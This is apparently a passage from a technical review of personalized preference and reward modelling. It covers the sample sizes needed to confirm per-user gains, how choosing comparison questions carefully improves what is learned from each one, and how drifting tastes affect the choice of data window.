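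The flat curve on Community Alignment could therefore come from too few raters at the first stage rather than too few judgments at the second. Eldagla and colleagues had 941 raters with at least 100 pairs each, and repeating the adaptation test with most of them in the training group would help distinguish these explanations. P-GenRM is more flexible because it reads the text of past choices and writes new criteria for each prompt, but it can also pick up clues about a person's topics.

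### Verifying a gain for one person

Showing that a personal model accurately predicts a particular person's preferences takes many judgments, even though fitting the model may take few. The estimates below are illustrative calculations, not study results.

Suppose a personal model and a generic model make different predictions on 15% of pairs. On those pairs one of them is right and the other wrong. If the personal model is three points more accurate overall, it must be the one that is right on 9% of all pairs, and the generic model on 6%. The remaining 85% of pairs say nothing about which is better. A standard formula gives the number of test comparisons needed:

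N = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − a²))² / a².

Here d is the share of pairs on which the models disagree and a is the gain in accuracy, both written as fractions. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. With d = 0.15 and a = 0.03, N is about 1,300:

| Gain | Pairs on which the models disagree | Comparisons needed |
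|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 15% | 11,800 |
| 3 points | 15% | 1,300 |
| 5 points | 15% | 470 |
| 31 points | 50% | 40 |

The last row uses the gain that Eldagla and colleagues found for planted tastes in PRISM, with an assumed rate of disagreement. A gain that large is easy to confirm for one person, but confirming a gain of three points would take 1,300 comparisons. That is almost 22 hours of work at one minute per comparison, and none of those comparisons could also be used to fit the model.

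Pooling comparisons across people makes the test practical. In PRISM, 87 participants would supply 1,300 comparisons at the median of 15 held-out pairs each. With about 45 held-out pairs each, as in Eldagla and colleagues' Community Alignment sample, 29 raters would be enough. The Arena part of PersonalRewardBench appears to have only 284 test pairs for fine-tuned models, which would give about a one-in-four chance of detecting a three-point gain.

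These counts assume that the pairs are independent, which they are not in Community Alignment, where each choice supplies three pairs. Raters may also benefit by different amounts. Suppose the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of five points. The standard error of the average gain would then be 1.2 points in a test with 87 raters and 15 pairs each, but 2.3 points in a test with six raters and 218 pairs each, although the total number of pairs is about the same. As in the error bound, only adding raters reduces the error caused by differences between them.

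A pooled test shows only whether people gain on average, so a developer who finds a three-point average gain can't tell which users got it. With 45 test pairs from one person, a real three-point gain would be statistically significant only about 7% of the time. The developer would therefore have to turn personalization on for everyone, or for large groups, and accept that it will make predictions worse for some people.

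### Choosing informative questions

A developer can also get more from each judgment by choosing what to ask. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about a person's weight on a feature is

information = p × (1 − p) × Δ²,

where Δ is the difference between the two responses on that feature and p is the probability that the person picks the first. Information adds up over comparisons, and the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total:

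| Ten comparisons in which | Total information | Standard error of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| The responses differ by 1, and either choice is equally likely | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| The responses differ by 2, and either choice is equally likely | 10 | 0.32 |
| The responses differ by 1, and one choice is 90% likely | 0.9 | 1.05 |

Doubling the difference between responses improves precision as much as collecting four times as many comparisons. This is a reason to show raters clearly different responses, as Community Alignment did, but asking questions whose answers are nearly certain wastes their time.

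With several features, the information forms a table, or matrix, covering every combination of features. PReF asks about the combination that the person's past choices have revealed least about. Dan, the imaginary rater, first chose between two extra points of detail and one extra point of warmth. If PReF starts with a penalty of 0.1 on large weights, the uncertainty after that choice is nearly four times as large for the untested combination, one point of detail plus two of warmth, as for the tested one.

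A prediction may be near 50% because the model has too little data on the person so far, or because the person doesn't care which response they get. This rule distinguishes the two cases, and only pairs of the first kind are worth asking about. A rule that picked the pairs with predictions closest to 50% would select both kinds.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to models that generate images. Optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics that plans measurements to estimate something as precisely as possible. In each of six steps, the method writes four image prompts, phrase by phrase, and the user picks the best of four images. The method measures the information from each choice by how widely the four options' features are spread, so it looks for prompts whose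 images differ as much as possible in ways that matter for the estimate.

Planning the questions exactly would require knowing how likely the user is to pick each image, which depends on the taste the method is meant to learn. Schacht and colleagues instead assume that all four choices are equally likely. The problem then has a single best solution that a standard algorithm can find, and the developer can plan all the questions before the user answers any. The researchers also describe a version that revises the plan after each batch of answers.

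The tests used artificial tastes and the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which chose images to match ten styles, such as "noir" or "watercolor". After 10 to 50 rounds of six choices, the estimated taste predicted about 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's new choices, compared with 25% for guessing. With random questions, accuracy was lower after fewer rounds. No people took part, and a language model following a style description has a strong and fairly steady preference.

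Selecting which pairs to show people speeds up learning when there is a taste to learn. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, 15 selected pairs were as informative as about 40 random ones. Even if the same ratio held for real people, 50 selected pairs would be as informative as about 130 random ones, and Eldagla and colleagues found no gain for Community Alignment raters with nearly twice that many. Selection might still help those raters if the ordinary pairs rarely tested the tastes on which people differ. To find out, researchers would have to ask people new questions rather than reanalyze old choices.

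The responses in selected pairs also differ more sharply than those a chatbot user would normally see. A model trained on these pairs needs a separate test on ordinary responses, where the differences are smaller and people's choices are less predictable.

### Preferences that drift

More judgments always help if a person's taste stays the same. If it changes, old judgments become misleading. Suppose someone judges ten pairs a month, and the responses in each pair differ by 1 on some feature. Each judgment then measures the person's weight on that feature with a standard error of about 2. Suppose also that the weight shifts at random by about 0.2 each month. A developer can average the judgments from the last few months or from the last few years:

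| Months of judgments used | Judgments | Typical error, steady taste | Typical error, drifting taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 120 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 240 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

When a person's tastes drift, about six months of judgments is best, and two years' worth is less accurate than two months' worth. Giving recent judgments more weight would work slightly better than a sharp cutoff, but no method could bring the error close to the 0.13 possible with steady tastes. These numbers are invented. The best window for real users depends on how fast their tastes change, and existing preference datasets contain very little information about that.

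There is some evidence that people's judgments change over time. The annotator who rated images again after six months had become more critical of how the images represented people. Judgments seem steadier over shorter periods. Arnav Raj found that PRISM participants' earlier ratings predicted their latest ratings nearly as well as randomly chosen ones, although his method corrects only for how people use the rating scale. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy studied changing preferences on PRISM, but they simulated the change by reversing people's ratings.

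A change of subject can also look like a change of taste. P-GenRM described the criteria of one PRISM participant, who wanted creativity in music recommendations and philosophical engagement in a discussion of moral responsibility. A model with one fixed list of weights would treat a move from music to ethics as drift and discard the older judgments, which would be useful again the next time the person asked about music.

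The way researchers split their data determines whether drift in people's tastes lowers a method's measured accuracy. Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on the last 30% of each person's conversations, so any change in taste would have lowered its accuracy. A random split puts early and late judgments in both the training and the test data, which hides most of this loss. Comparing the same model's accuracy under both kinds of split would give a rough measure of drift, if the judgments span months and people keep asking about similar things.
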